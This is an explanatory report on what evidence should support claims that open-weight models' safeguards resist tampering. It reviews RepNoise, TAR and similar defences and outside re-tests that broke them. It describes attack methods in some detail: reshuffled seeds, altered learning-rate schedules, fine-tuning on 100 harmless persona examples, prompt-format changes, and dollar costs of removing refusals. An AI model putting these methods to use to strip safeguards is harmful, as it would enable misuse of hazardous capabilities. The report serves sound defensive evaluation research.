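# What Evidence Should Back a Developer's Claim That Safeguards Resist Tampering?

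## What a tamper-resistance claim says

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a user. A person who has the weights can run the model on private hardware, alter it and pass copies on. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the looser term "open source" because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training code.

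Developers try to limit misuse by building safeguards into a model's weights, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests. Tampering is any change to the weights, or to the values the model computes as it runs, that can weaken those safeguards. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such changes. Tse and colleagues argue that once the weights are public, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives tampering.

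A company that keeps its weights private and serves the model through its own interface can also check who its customers are, screen requests and answers with separate filters, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A developer loses these controls once other people run the model, because users who hold the weights can leave out the filters and the developer doesn't see their requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing open models with their safeguards removed, concludes that defenders of open models have few methods and attackers have many.

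Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers. Outside evaluators found the update excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can stop hosting an open model, but existing copies stay in use. Evidence that the safeguards hold is therefore most useful before release, while the developer can still decide not to release the model.

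The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a safeguard, so the concern is the highly motivated minority.

### Safeguards and the ways around them

Refusal training uses examples to teach a model to decline harmful requests, though the model may still know the answers. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A developer can also simulate attacks on the model during training and adjust its weights so that the attacks achieve less, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Some self-destructive designs are meant to ruin the model's general abilities if someone retrains it for harm, leaving the attacker with nothing useful.

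Attackers have a similar range of methods. Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on data the attacker chooses and can change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, which takes far less computing power. An attacker can also edit the weights directly without further training, for instance by deleting some of them or merging the model with another. Or an attacker can leave the stored weights alone and change the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes while processing text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts changes to either weights or activations as tampering.

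People can also break safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A developer might reasonably claim only that ordinary customers will not do this unknowingly. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) calls this an average-case safety problem and distinguishes it from the worst-case security problem, in which the developer wants to stop every adversary. Evidence about ordinary customers does little to support the security claim, which is the one at issue when the concern is weapons.

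### The parts of a claim

Qi and colleagues use the ratings of residential safes as a model for stating such a claim. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for fifteen minutes. It doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. A claim about an AI model also needs to specify the attacker's skill, tools and time, plus a few details that safes do not require.

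A tamper-resistance claim has to name what the safeguard protects, whether a behaviour such as refusing or a body of knowledge such as virology, and which attacks the claim covers. Much of the research has considered only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticises this as an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because users can manipulate a model's internal representations with far fewer resources. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two low-resource attacks, without any training, raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97% on defences built to withstand fine-tuning.

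The next part of the claim is the attack budget, which is the compute, data, time, skill and number of attempts that the attacker may use. Researchers often give it in training steps, where one step is a single update of the weights on a batch of examples. Steps are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of cost. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

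Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's own. An attack budget that matches the typical user is too small because, as they point out, a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. At the upper end, Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably exclude attackers willing to use a significant fraction of the original training compute, since they could train a model without safeguards anyway.

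Under a utility constraint, an attack counts as successful only if the model stays generally capable. In *TamperBench*, a standard set of tampering tests, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) require that the attacked model lose no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this rule, they got models that looked harmful by the usual measure but had lost so much ability that they might be of little practical help to a criminal. Developers must also keep the model useful when they defend it. As Tamirisa and colleagues observe, overwriting a model with random noise would make it highly tamper-resistant, but it would also make the model useless. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to define a successful defence, therefore requires that the defended model perform about as well as before. An optional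 condition is that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, since otherwise they would have an innocent reason to undo the defence.

The last part is the failure threshold, the level of harmfulness at which the developer accepts that the safeguards have failed. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* considers two thresholds. The strict one is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. The lenient one is the harmfulness of an undefended model after a successful attack, but the paper does not call staying below that level an actual defence.

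### The lowest cost to break

With these parts in place, tamper resistance becomes a quantity. Let *S* be the set of permitted attacks, *h* the failure threshold and *u* the lowest acceptable utility. Then:

cost to break = the smallest cost(*a*) among all attacks *a* in *S* for which harm(*a*) ≥ *h* and utility(*a*) ≥ *u*

Here harm(*a*) and utility(*a*) are measurements of the model after attack *a*. If no attack in *S* meets both conditions, the cost to break is infinite. The developer claims that this cost exceeds some budget *B*.

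Similar definitions are common in the research. *Representation Noising* (2024) states that a defence should maximise the minimum number of training steps a successful attack needs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of steps the fastest attack in a stated family needs to reach a threshold. It notes that a claim about the compute an attack needs must also count any preparation before training starts. Because the result depends on when the model first crosses the threshold, it helps to measure during training. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, tracks the model throughout fine-tuning instead of checking it only before and after.

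Most developers cannot hope to make tampering impossible. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls resistance strong when no amount of training pushes the model past the threshold, and weak when training does so only after more steps than the attacker is able to run. Casper and colleagues say that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Researchers developing recent defences tend to accept this. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) says that its method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

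The claim is hard to support with evidence because the definition covers all attacks in *S*. Suppose testers try twenty attacks and the cheapest success costs $3,000. The true cost to break is then at most $3,000, since an untested attack might succeed for $40. More testing can only lower this figure, so it gives an upper bound on the cost, whereas the developer is claiming a lower bound. Failed attacks do not establish that lower bound either. If all twenty fail within $10,000, the testers know for certain only that those twenty cost more than $10,000. They cannot try every attack, because even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, training algorithm, length and size of updates. The average cost across attacks is also misleading, because an attacker will choose the cheapest one.

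Che and colleagues make the corresponding point about harm, that the worst behaviour found by searching through prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. A tampering test is also a finite search, so Tse and colleagues overstate its value if, in crediting simulated tampering with "tighter upper bounds", they mean a bound on what tampering can achieve. The experiments by Che and colleagues support a narrower claim. In them, fine-tuning attacks generally drew out more harmful behaviour than the best prompt-based attacks did, so fine-tuning attacks can serve as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve.

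Failed attacks are still useful evidence. Twenty varied, well-funded failures by people who wanted to succeed justify more confidence than three half-hearted ones. But readers can judge how good the search for a successful attack was only if the developer describes it.

### Three claims in one sentence

A developer might write in a release announcement that its safeguards resist tampering. This could mean that the model will still refuse harmful requests after someone has tampered with it, or that the model lacks certain dangerous knowledge and restoring it would take substantial resources. Readers may also infer that the release adds little danger to the world, which can be true even if the safeguards fail completely.

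The usual evidence about refusals is the StrongREJECT score. An automated grader reads each harmful request and the model's response, then gives a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Hossain and colleagues chose StrongREJECT as their main measure of harm partly because its scores agree closely with those of human readers. However, a convincing answer can be wrong, and a model with no knowledge of virology can still be made to write confidently about it. A high score after tampering therefore shows that the model no longer refuses, but not that its answers would help anyone.

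To measure knowledge, most researchers use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security, and each has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues, who used the benchmark later the same year, count 3,668. The questions test expert knowledge close to the hazardous kind, such as a precursor or component of it, rather than weapon-making instructions. Li and colleagues removed sensitive material before publishing.

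Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a workable sequence of steps. A low score may also reflect how the model was tested. Qi and colleagues retested a model that scored near chance under the standard procedure, and it got more than 45% right when they put the questions in its normal chat format and read its written answers.

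The claim about added danger calls for different evidence. The developer removes the safeguards, trains the model for the dangerous task and measures what it can do, which is a worst-case capability test. The developer then compares the result with what existing models and other sources already offer, and the difference is the marginal risk. If the model merely repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere, Tse and colleagues say, its net added risk is minimal. Durable refusals are not evidence that the marginal risk is low, and a developer who has shown that it is low does not need them.

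Suppose the developer used unlearning to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the claim is about that knowledge. A testable version, with figures invented for illustration, would be that no attacker working within set limits can raise the released model above 50% on WMDP's biology questions while keeping 90% of its MMLU-Pro score. The attacker may use full or low-rank fine-tuning, direct weight edits or changes to activations, alone or in combination, and may spend at most $20,000 over at most 500 attempts. The version of Llama 3 that Che and colleagues used scored 70% on the WMDP biology questions before any unlearning, so 50% is a little over halfway from guessing to that score. The claim doesn't cover refusals, or an attacker who spends $50,000. Unlike the original sentence, this version could be refuted by a single successful run within the stated limits.

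## Defences tested by their authors, then by others

The people who build a new safeguard are usually the first to attack it. They know the method and can run many attacks easily, but they also decide which attacks to run and when to stop. Two defences from 2024 show how much the results can change when someone else does the testing. Representation Noising (RepNoise) was meant to stop fine-tuning from making a model answer harmful questions. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) was meant mainly to stop fine-tuning from restoring knowledge relevant to weapons. Qi and colleagues chose to re-test these two because both papers define the attacker and state what would count as failure.

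Both defences protect small Llama models that are far behind today's open-weight models, so the scores below are out of date. But the testing mistakes could occur with a model of any size.

### How RepNoise works

Earlier research suggested that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and only bypasses them, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings them back. *Representation Noising* describes an attempt to remove the information behind those abilities. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next layer. If the representations of harmful text carried no usable information, an attacker would have little to build on.

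The RepNoise team trains the model on a loss with three parts. A loss is a number that training tries to lower, and for language models it normally measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Writing *L* for that prediction error, the RepNoise loss is:

loss = *L*(harmless text) − *β* · *L*(harmful text) + *α* · *N*

The first term keeps the model good at ordinary text. The second has a minus sign, so lowering the total raises the model's error on harmful answers. *N* measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise, so lowering it makes them more like noise. The developer sets *α* and *β* to decide how much the last two terms count.

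The team's mathematical argument for the noise term treats an attack as a path from the released weights to harmful ones. The chance of completing the path in a given time depends on how far apart the two sets of weights are and how many routes connect them. Under a simplified approximation, the team proves that this chance is lowest when the representations hold the least information about the harmful text.

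The experiments showed a more practical reason for the noise term. Without it, training mostly changed the last few layers and left the earlier ones able to represent harmful text. When the team froze roughly the first ten layers while applying the full defence, the resulting model scored 0.73 for harmfulness after a mild attack, compared with 0.08 when every layer could change.

These scores come from an automated classifier that rates answers from 0 to 1. The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories such as animal abuse and violent crime. The team ran six fine-tuning attacks, using 1,000 or 10,000 examples at each of three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The undefended model started at 0.05 and ended between 0.47 and 0.74. The RepNoise model ended between 0.08 and 0.13, and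 none of the other defences tested held up against all six attacks.

The defended model also lost almost nothing on general tests, and people could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks. When the team left five types of harm out of the defence training and attacked with those types, the score never rose above 0.14.

*Representation Noising* reports that attackers could break its defence, RepNoise, with higher learning rates and more data, or by training on harmful questions from a different collection. The paper says that RepNoise "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence", and claims strong resistance only to attacks of the kind the team had run.

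### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues build their defence in two stages. The first, which they call Random Mapping, resembles RepNoise. They train the model to move its representations of dangerous text towards fixed random vectors, while ordinary training on other text preserves its general abilities. This stage alone lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the WMDP biology questions to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It did little against tampering, as fine-tuning attacks raised the score back to 59.4% on average.

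The second stage adds the resistance by rehearsing attacks. The developers repeat the following round 750 times:

1. They take the current model and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along those 64 steps, they measure how well the attack is going, using dangerous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. They calculate which changes to the weights would make the attack go worse, then return to the model as it was before the attack and apply the changes there.
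4. In the same update, they add a penalty that keeps the model's predictions and representations of ordinary text close to what they were.

In symbols, they look for weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ · average of *R*(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*₂ · *K*(*θ*)

where attack(*θ*) is the model after a simulated attack, *R* is low when the attack has gone badly, *K* is low when ordinary abilities are intact, and the two *λ*s set the balance. An exact calculation would have to trace how each starting weight affects all 64 steps, which is too expensive for a model with billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the starting weights. A change that would hurt the attacker at the end of the shift then counts as a change to make at the start.

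The choice of *R* made a large difference. The team first tried rewarding the model when the attacker's prediction error was high, but the model learned to make the error jump in the first few steps of an attack, after which it quickly fell. They switched to entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next words. With entropy, the simulated attacker made no progress throughout the 64 steps. In a test of 1,000 steps, the attacker's error stopped falling after about 200 steps and stayed high. The same attack overcame another unlearning method in fewer than 20 steps.

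For the main evaluation, the team attacked the finished model in 28 ways. Most attacks ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000, nearly eighty times the length of the rehearsals. Before the attacks, the TAR model scored 24.0% on the biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the original model. Afterwards it averaged 31.3%, while models with four alternative defences averaged between 57% and 60%. The paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and its abstract said adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

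The team also built a version of TAR to protect refusals, with much weaker results. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Qi and colleagues left that version out of their re-test because its reported benefit was marginal.

Even in the original TAR paper, the defence failed against both attacks that used low-rank fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues suggested that later work could easily fix this. They had also added one type of attack to the rehearsals after it broke earlier versions of the defence. Without that addition, the average score after attack was 50.2% instead of 31.3%. They took this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time, but it also means that much of TAR's measured strength depended on the team having thought of the right attack beforehand.

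### The same attacks, run five times

Qi and colleagues used the models that the two teams had released. They stayed within the original threat models, which covered only fine-tuning, and began with the original code and attack settings. Their first change was to shuffle the training examples. Fine-tuning on the same data in a different order leads to somewhat different weights. They ran each attack with five random seeds, which are numbers that determine the order.

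The RepNoise team had switched shuffling off, so their attack produced the same result every time. Qi and colleagues could reproduce the published scores with shuffling off, but the scores varied widely when they turned it on. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The original paper had reported scores of 0.10 to 0.13 at those learning rates, where the undefended model scored above 0.7.

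The TAR code was set to shuffle the data, but a software tool it used could cancel the shuffling without warning. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data beforehand and repeated three of the original attacks. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the re-test, the best of five runs for each attack raised the score from about 25% to over 60%, most of the way back to the original model's score.

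The published figures for both defences fell within the range of the new ones, so there is no reason to think that either team misreported its results. Each team had seen one of the many outcomes the process can produce. An attacker can repeat the process and keep the best model. If a single run has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Repeating the process takes little time because each run is short, and the defender cannot control which seeds the attacker tries.

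### Other training code and another schedule

Both teams had written their own attack code. Qi and colleagues repeated the tests with a standard training library from Hugging Face, which a large community had used and improved for years. With this library, attacks on both defences succeeded more often and the results varied less. The RepNoise model became about as easy to corrupt as the undefended model.

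Part of the difference may come from mistakes in the RepNoise code. It trained the simulated attacker to predict the questions and the padding (filler that makes all examples the same length), when only the answers mattered. This made the simulated attacker weaker than a real one would be. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. To check whether this overlap had affected their own results, they assembled 4,986 new attack examples and 699 test questions with no overlap. The RepNoise model again did no better than the undefended one.

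One of the original attacks on TAR succeeded or failed depending on the random seed. It succeeded consistently after a small change to its learning-rate schedule, which determines how the learning rate rises and falls during training. The change did not noticeably increase the computation required.

Qi and colleagues found this schedule by studying why TAR sometimes worked. In the attacks that failed, the first few steps produced enormous updates to the weights, and the model's prediction error jumped. They suspect that these updates damaged the model so badly that further training could not recover its knowledge. When they kept the early steps stable, the error fell smoothly towards zero and the model regained most of its biology score.

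The TAR team had noticed a similar problem with their first choice of loss and believed they had solved it. In their 1,000-step test, the attacker's error stayed high. This could mean that the barrier lasted throughout the attack, but it fits equally well with a model that broke in the first few steps and never recovered. If the model did break early, a stable start to the attack would remove most of the protection, however long the original test had run.

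### Training on harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on data with no dangerous content. For RepNoise, they used two sets of 100 harmless examples. One gave the model a new, obedient persona, and the other contained ordinary questions and answers. Either set largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The computation required was of the same order of magnitude as in the original attacks.

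*Representation Noising* had reported that the defence could mitigate both kinds of attack. The successful attacks are stronger evidence, because they show that an attacker needs at most 100 examples and that a filter for harmful data would catch none of them.

For TAR, Qi and colleagues trained on the retain set, the text Tamirisa and colleagues had used to preserve the model's other abilities. This too restored most of the biology score. Qi and colleagues conclude that the dangerous knowledge had remained in the model throughout, because training on unrelated text cannot teach it. The argument is less convincing for TAR than for RepNoise, because TAR's retain set came from a collection filtered for relevance to biology. Although the set left out the passages on cellular biology, it was not entirely unrelated to the test.

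In some runs, though, fine-tuning on biology text also raised the TAR model's scores on the chemistry and computer security questions to near their original level. Biology text contains little that would teach a model about computer security, so the model probably still had that knowledge before the fine-tuning.

### Another prompt format, and a second model

The first TAR model revealed some of its knowledge even without fine-tuning. It scored above 45% in the chat-format test by Qi and colleagues described earlier. The standard WMDP test checks only which of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's next word, so a model can do badly on it and still give the right answer in a sentence. Even with the standard scoring, inserting the special marker that normally opens a text raised the TAR model's score from 24.0% to 39.8%, while the undefended model's score changed by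 only about two points.

After Qi and colleagues had finished testing this model, the TAR team released a second, retrained one. Its biology score stayed between 24% and 29% with or without the chat format and the marker. At the team's request, Qi and colleagues used the second model for their main results, including the recovery to above 60% described earlier. Retraining had therefore stopped prompt changes from raising the score, but fine-tuning could still raise it.

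The second model also had a new fault, often answering basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with strings of unrelated words and symbols. Qi and colleagues measured this on 100 harmless questions using perplexity, which is higher when text is less fluent. The undefended model's answers scored 3.8, the first TAR model's 5.0 and the second's 16.4.

They then gave both TAR models a wider set of tests than the original paper had used. All figures are percentages:

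| Test | No defence | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

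The original paper had measured ordinary abilities mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where the model lost about ten points. The model lost nearly all its ability in school mathematics, because its output often turned to gibberish partway through an answer. A developer could not reasonably release such a model as a general assistant. The low biology score is also harder to interpret, since a model that struggles to produce sentences will do badly on many subjects that nobody tried to remove.

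The last two rows of the table show that TAR weakened refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that training the model on the new defence may have undone some of its earlier safety training. A developer who relied on TAR for its knowledge claim would have had to retest its refusal claim.

### Twenty-eight attacks and one average

Qi and colleagues found that 20 of the 28 adversaries used to test the defence in biology took the same approach, fine-tuning on one collection of biology text. They differed in settings such as the learning rate, the schedule and the number of examples per step. The other eight used three other datasets. Whatever stopped one of the twenty probably stopped the rest, so their failures are not twenty separate pieces of evidence.

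The main results table in the TAR paper gave the average over all 28 attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it to 70%. The average is 28.2%, which looks like a successful defence. If the testers add twenty more variants of an attack that fails, the average drops to 26.9%, although the model is as easy to break as before. In the real list, the two low-rank attacks worked best but carried only 7% of the weight in the average.

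An attacker who reads the TAR paper can start with low-rank fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend emphasising the worst result across several seeds rather than the average. They also advise developers either to search the whole range of attacks a claim covers or to narrow the claim.

An average would suit the more modest claim that safeguards resist accidental damage by ordinary customers. Qi and colleagues accept this as a useful aim if the developer states it clearly. But the attacks would then have to resemble what customers really do, and a list dominated by one dataset doesn't meet that requirement.

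### What the TAR team changed

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They explained that biology text had contaminated the first model's retain set, so training had preserved some of the subject it was supposed to remove. They took that text out and trained the second model. They also confirmed that the outcome of an attack depends on the order of the data. In the abstract, they changed the claim of resistance from "thousands" of fine-tuning steps to "hundreds".

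The new evaluation matches the smaller claim. It has 26 attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and computer security, all run for 500 steps with three seeds. The average biology score after attack rose from the original 31.3% to 35.2%, even though the attacks are shorter.

Some problems remain in the revised paper. Twenty of the 26 biology attacks still train on the same text collection. The list of attacks omits the schedule with which Qi and colleagues succeeded most consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues average each attack's results over three seeds, so one success and two failures would appear as a middling score. The paper is better evidence of how long typical attacks take than of how little effort a successful attack needs.

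Still, both teams had made the re-test possible by publishing their code and models. Qi and colleagues also consulted both teams to check that the new experiments were faithful to the originals. If a developer releases only a score, outsiders cannot find a shuffling error or an overlap in the data.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The largest attack in the original RepNoise paper used 10,000 examples, or about 2,500 training steps, and the defence appeared to hold. Qi and colleagues made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one with 1,000 examples, or about 250 steps. Their attacks with harmless data took roughly 50 steps at most. The original TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues broke the defence within 1,000.

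The outside figures are only upper bounds. Qi and colleagues fixed the length of each attack in advance and did not look for the shortest one that would work, so either defence may break in even fewer steps. On the evidence so far, RepNoise resists for fewer than 250 steps and TAR for fewer than 1,000, whereas their developers had reported resistance into the thousands.

Two defences are too few to calculate a standard correction for developers' own figures, but those figures are likely to overstate resistance. Mistakes in attack code, a single seed and a narrow choice of settings all tend to make attacks look weaker than they are, and a team that sees its defence hold has little reason to look for such mistakes. A figure from the developers alone is therefore best read as the effort required by the particular attacks they tried.

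## How much effort the attacker was allowed

Suppose a developer attacks its own model for 500 training steps and the safeguard holds. Anyone who downloads the model can train it for 5,000. The developer could test longer attacks before release, but an attacker decides how long to train afterwards and can always train for longer than the developer tested.

Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise and TAR by changing details such as the order of the data and the learning-rate schedule. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. They used one dataset and one kind of attack throughout, and followed each run well beyond its early steps. None of the attacks exploited knowledge of a particular defence.

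### How defences represent the attacker

Before running any attacks, Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later. They sorted the defences into four templates by how each represents the future attacker during training. All fifteen include an ordinary loss, *L*, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well.

Some defences prepare the model for small shifts in its weights or activations. If *θ* stands for the weights and *Δ* for the set of shifts that the developer considers, training minimises

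the largest value of *L*(*θ* + *δ*) for any shift *δ* in *Δ*

plus a term that preserves general ability. A defence called Vaccine shifts the activations. Another, VAA, shifts the weights and concentrates on the refusals that the model currently handles worst.

Other defences simulate an attack and then judge the result. They minimise

*L*(*θ*) + *λ* · *R*(*θ*′)

where *θ*′ is the model after the simulated attack, *R* is a penalty on that model, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. TAR rehearses 64 steps. Booster rehearses a single step and penalises the progress the attacker makes with it. CTRAP also rehearses one step, but trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error message, so that harmful training ruins the model.

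A third template, which includes RepNoise, removes information from the model's representations of harmful text. The last template, which doesn't simulate an attack, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities. SDD, for example, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. An attacker who then trains the model to give relevant answers should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

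| Template | Defences tested | Defences surveyed only |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | T-Vaccine, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | None | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Simulated attack | Booster, CTRAP | TAR, MLAC, Antibody, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Trap | SDD | SEAM |

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates protect the model only against limited attacks, such as shifts up to a certain size or an attack of a certain length, and that nothing maintains the protection after release. Enough training should therefore move the model outside the range the developer prepared for. This is a good reason to expect failure at larger budgets, but it isn't a proof. A model trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps might happen to resist 6,000, and the argument can't be used to calculate where resistance ends.

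### Following the attack as it continues

Zloczower and colleagues built six of the defences into four chat models with seven to eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They attacked every model with low-rank fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers from BeaverTails. Each run went through the examples three times, eight per step, which took 3,375 steps. They used three learning rates, making 72 runs on defended models, and ran the same attacks on the four original models for comparison.

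The model was saved and tested at 21 points in each run. Harmfulness was measured with the StrongREJECT score on 1,000 questions from outside the attack data, and capability with 600 multiple-choice questions from four general tests.

Cost curves plot a model's harmfulness and capability against the amount of text the attacker has trained on. In an invented example, an undefended model reaches a harmfulness of 0.3 after 200 steps and a defended one after 1,000, so the defence has made the attacker train five times as long. A test that stopped at 500 steps would have missed the failure and could have led to a report that the defence worked.

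The idea comes from research on fooling image classifiers and similar systems. Zloczower and colleagues cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), in which Carlini and colleagues advise testers to plot an attack's success against its number of iterations and check that doubling the iterations does not raise the success rate. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

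The undefended model's score after the same attack matters as much as the length of the run. If a defended model ends with a harmfulness of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended model ends at 0.53, the defence has achieved almost nothing. The score is below 1 because of the attack, the model or the grader, but without the baseline a reader could wrongly conclude that the defended model had kept about half of its protection.

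### The results of the 72 runs

In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

The count of 72 out of 72 gives an increase of 0.022 the same weight as one of 0.520, so the comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defences made practically no difference to the final result, with the defended models ending between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528.

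On Llama-2 at the same learning rate, the attack raised the Vaccine model's harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 and its capability from 0.451 to 0.537.

VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate. However, this model was already much less capable before the attack, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the original Zephyr. After the attack at the highest learning rate, it scored 0.378. A developer would have to decide whether anyone would want a model with this resistance if its capability score was more than a third lower than the original's.

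Some other attacks restored harmful behaviour but damaged the model. On Zephyr at the highest learning rate, the CTRAP model's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while its capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That loss of about 13% is slightly more than the 10% that Hossain and colleagues allow on their own capability test. On Qwen3, the VAA model's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would have done better to stop earlier, and the saved points along the curve make it possible to look for a better stopping point.

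Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of these defences delay harmful fine-tuning, but their curves suggest that the delay was often short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first of the three passes through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. The longer training therefore mattered less than the paper's title suggests, and many of the defences would have failed a test of about 1,100 steps.

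The study also has limits. It used one dataset, one type of attack and one random seed per run, and tested no defence based on removing information. The team built the defended models themselves and adapted SAM-unlearning, a method for removing biology knowledge, to preserve refusals instead. They used the capability questions to choose the settings for four of the defences, so those questions were not an independent check.

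The single seed barely weakens the results on Llama-3.1, because one successful run shows that an attack can work. It matters more for VAA on Zephyr, where the attack might have succeeded with another seed or a longer run.

The curves also don't show the shortest attack that would work. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps, so at step 104 it had reached only about 31% of its peak. Someone planning a short attack would raise the rate sooner and might break the model in fewer steps.

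### From steps to dollars

How much compute an attack of 3,375 steps takes depends on how much text each step contains and how large the model is. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the longest fine-tuning attacks in ten earlier studies of dual-use biology knowledge. Four of the studies stopped at 20 steps or fewer, and the longest attack ran for 3,000 steps with one example in each. Some of the attacks by Qi and colleagues ran for only 1,000 steps but used 64 examples in each, or 64,000 in total.

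O'Brien and colleagues' own attack on models trained without certain biology texts is large enough to be a useful example. It ran for up to 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion parameters and processed 305 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about 34 chip-hours.

A standard estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

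6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The model's pretraining used 550 billion tokens. If each token takes the same compute to process, the attack used about 0.06% of the pretraining compute. The share was higher in chip-hours, about 0.2% (34 out of 15,632), because the attack processed only a quarter as many tokens per chip-hour as pretraining did. An attacker with better-tuned software could probably do the same work in less time.

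On 28 November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H200 at $6.88 an hour, which makes the attack cost about $234. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists rates of $5.97 to $6.87 an hour for reserved chips in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, or $203 to $233 for the attack. But AWS rents these chips in groups of eight for at least one day, so the smallest bill would be about $1,150, enough for five such attacks.

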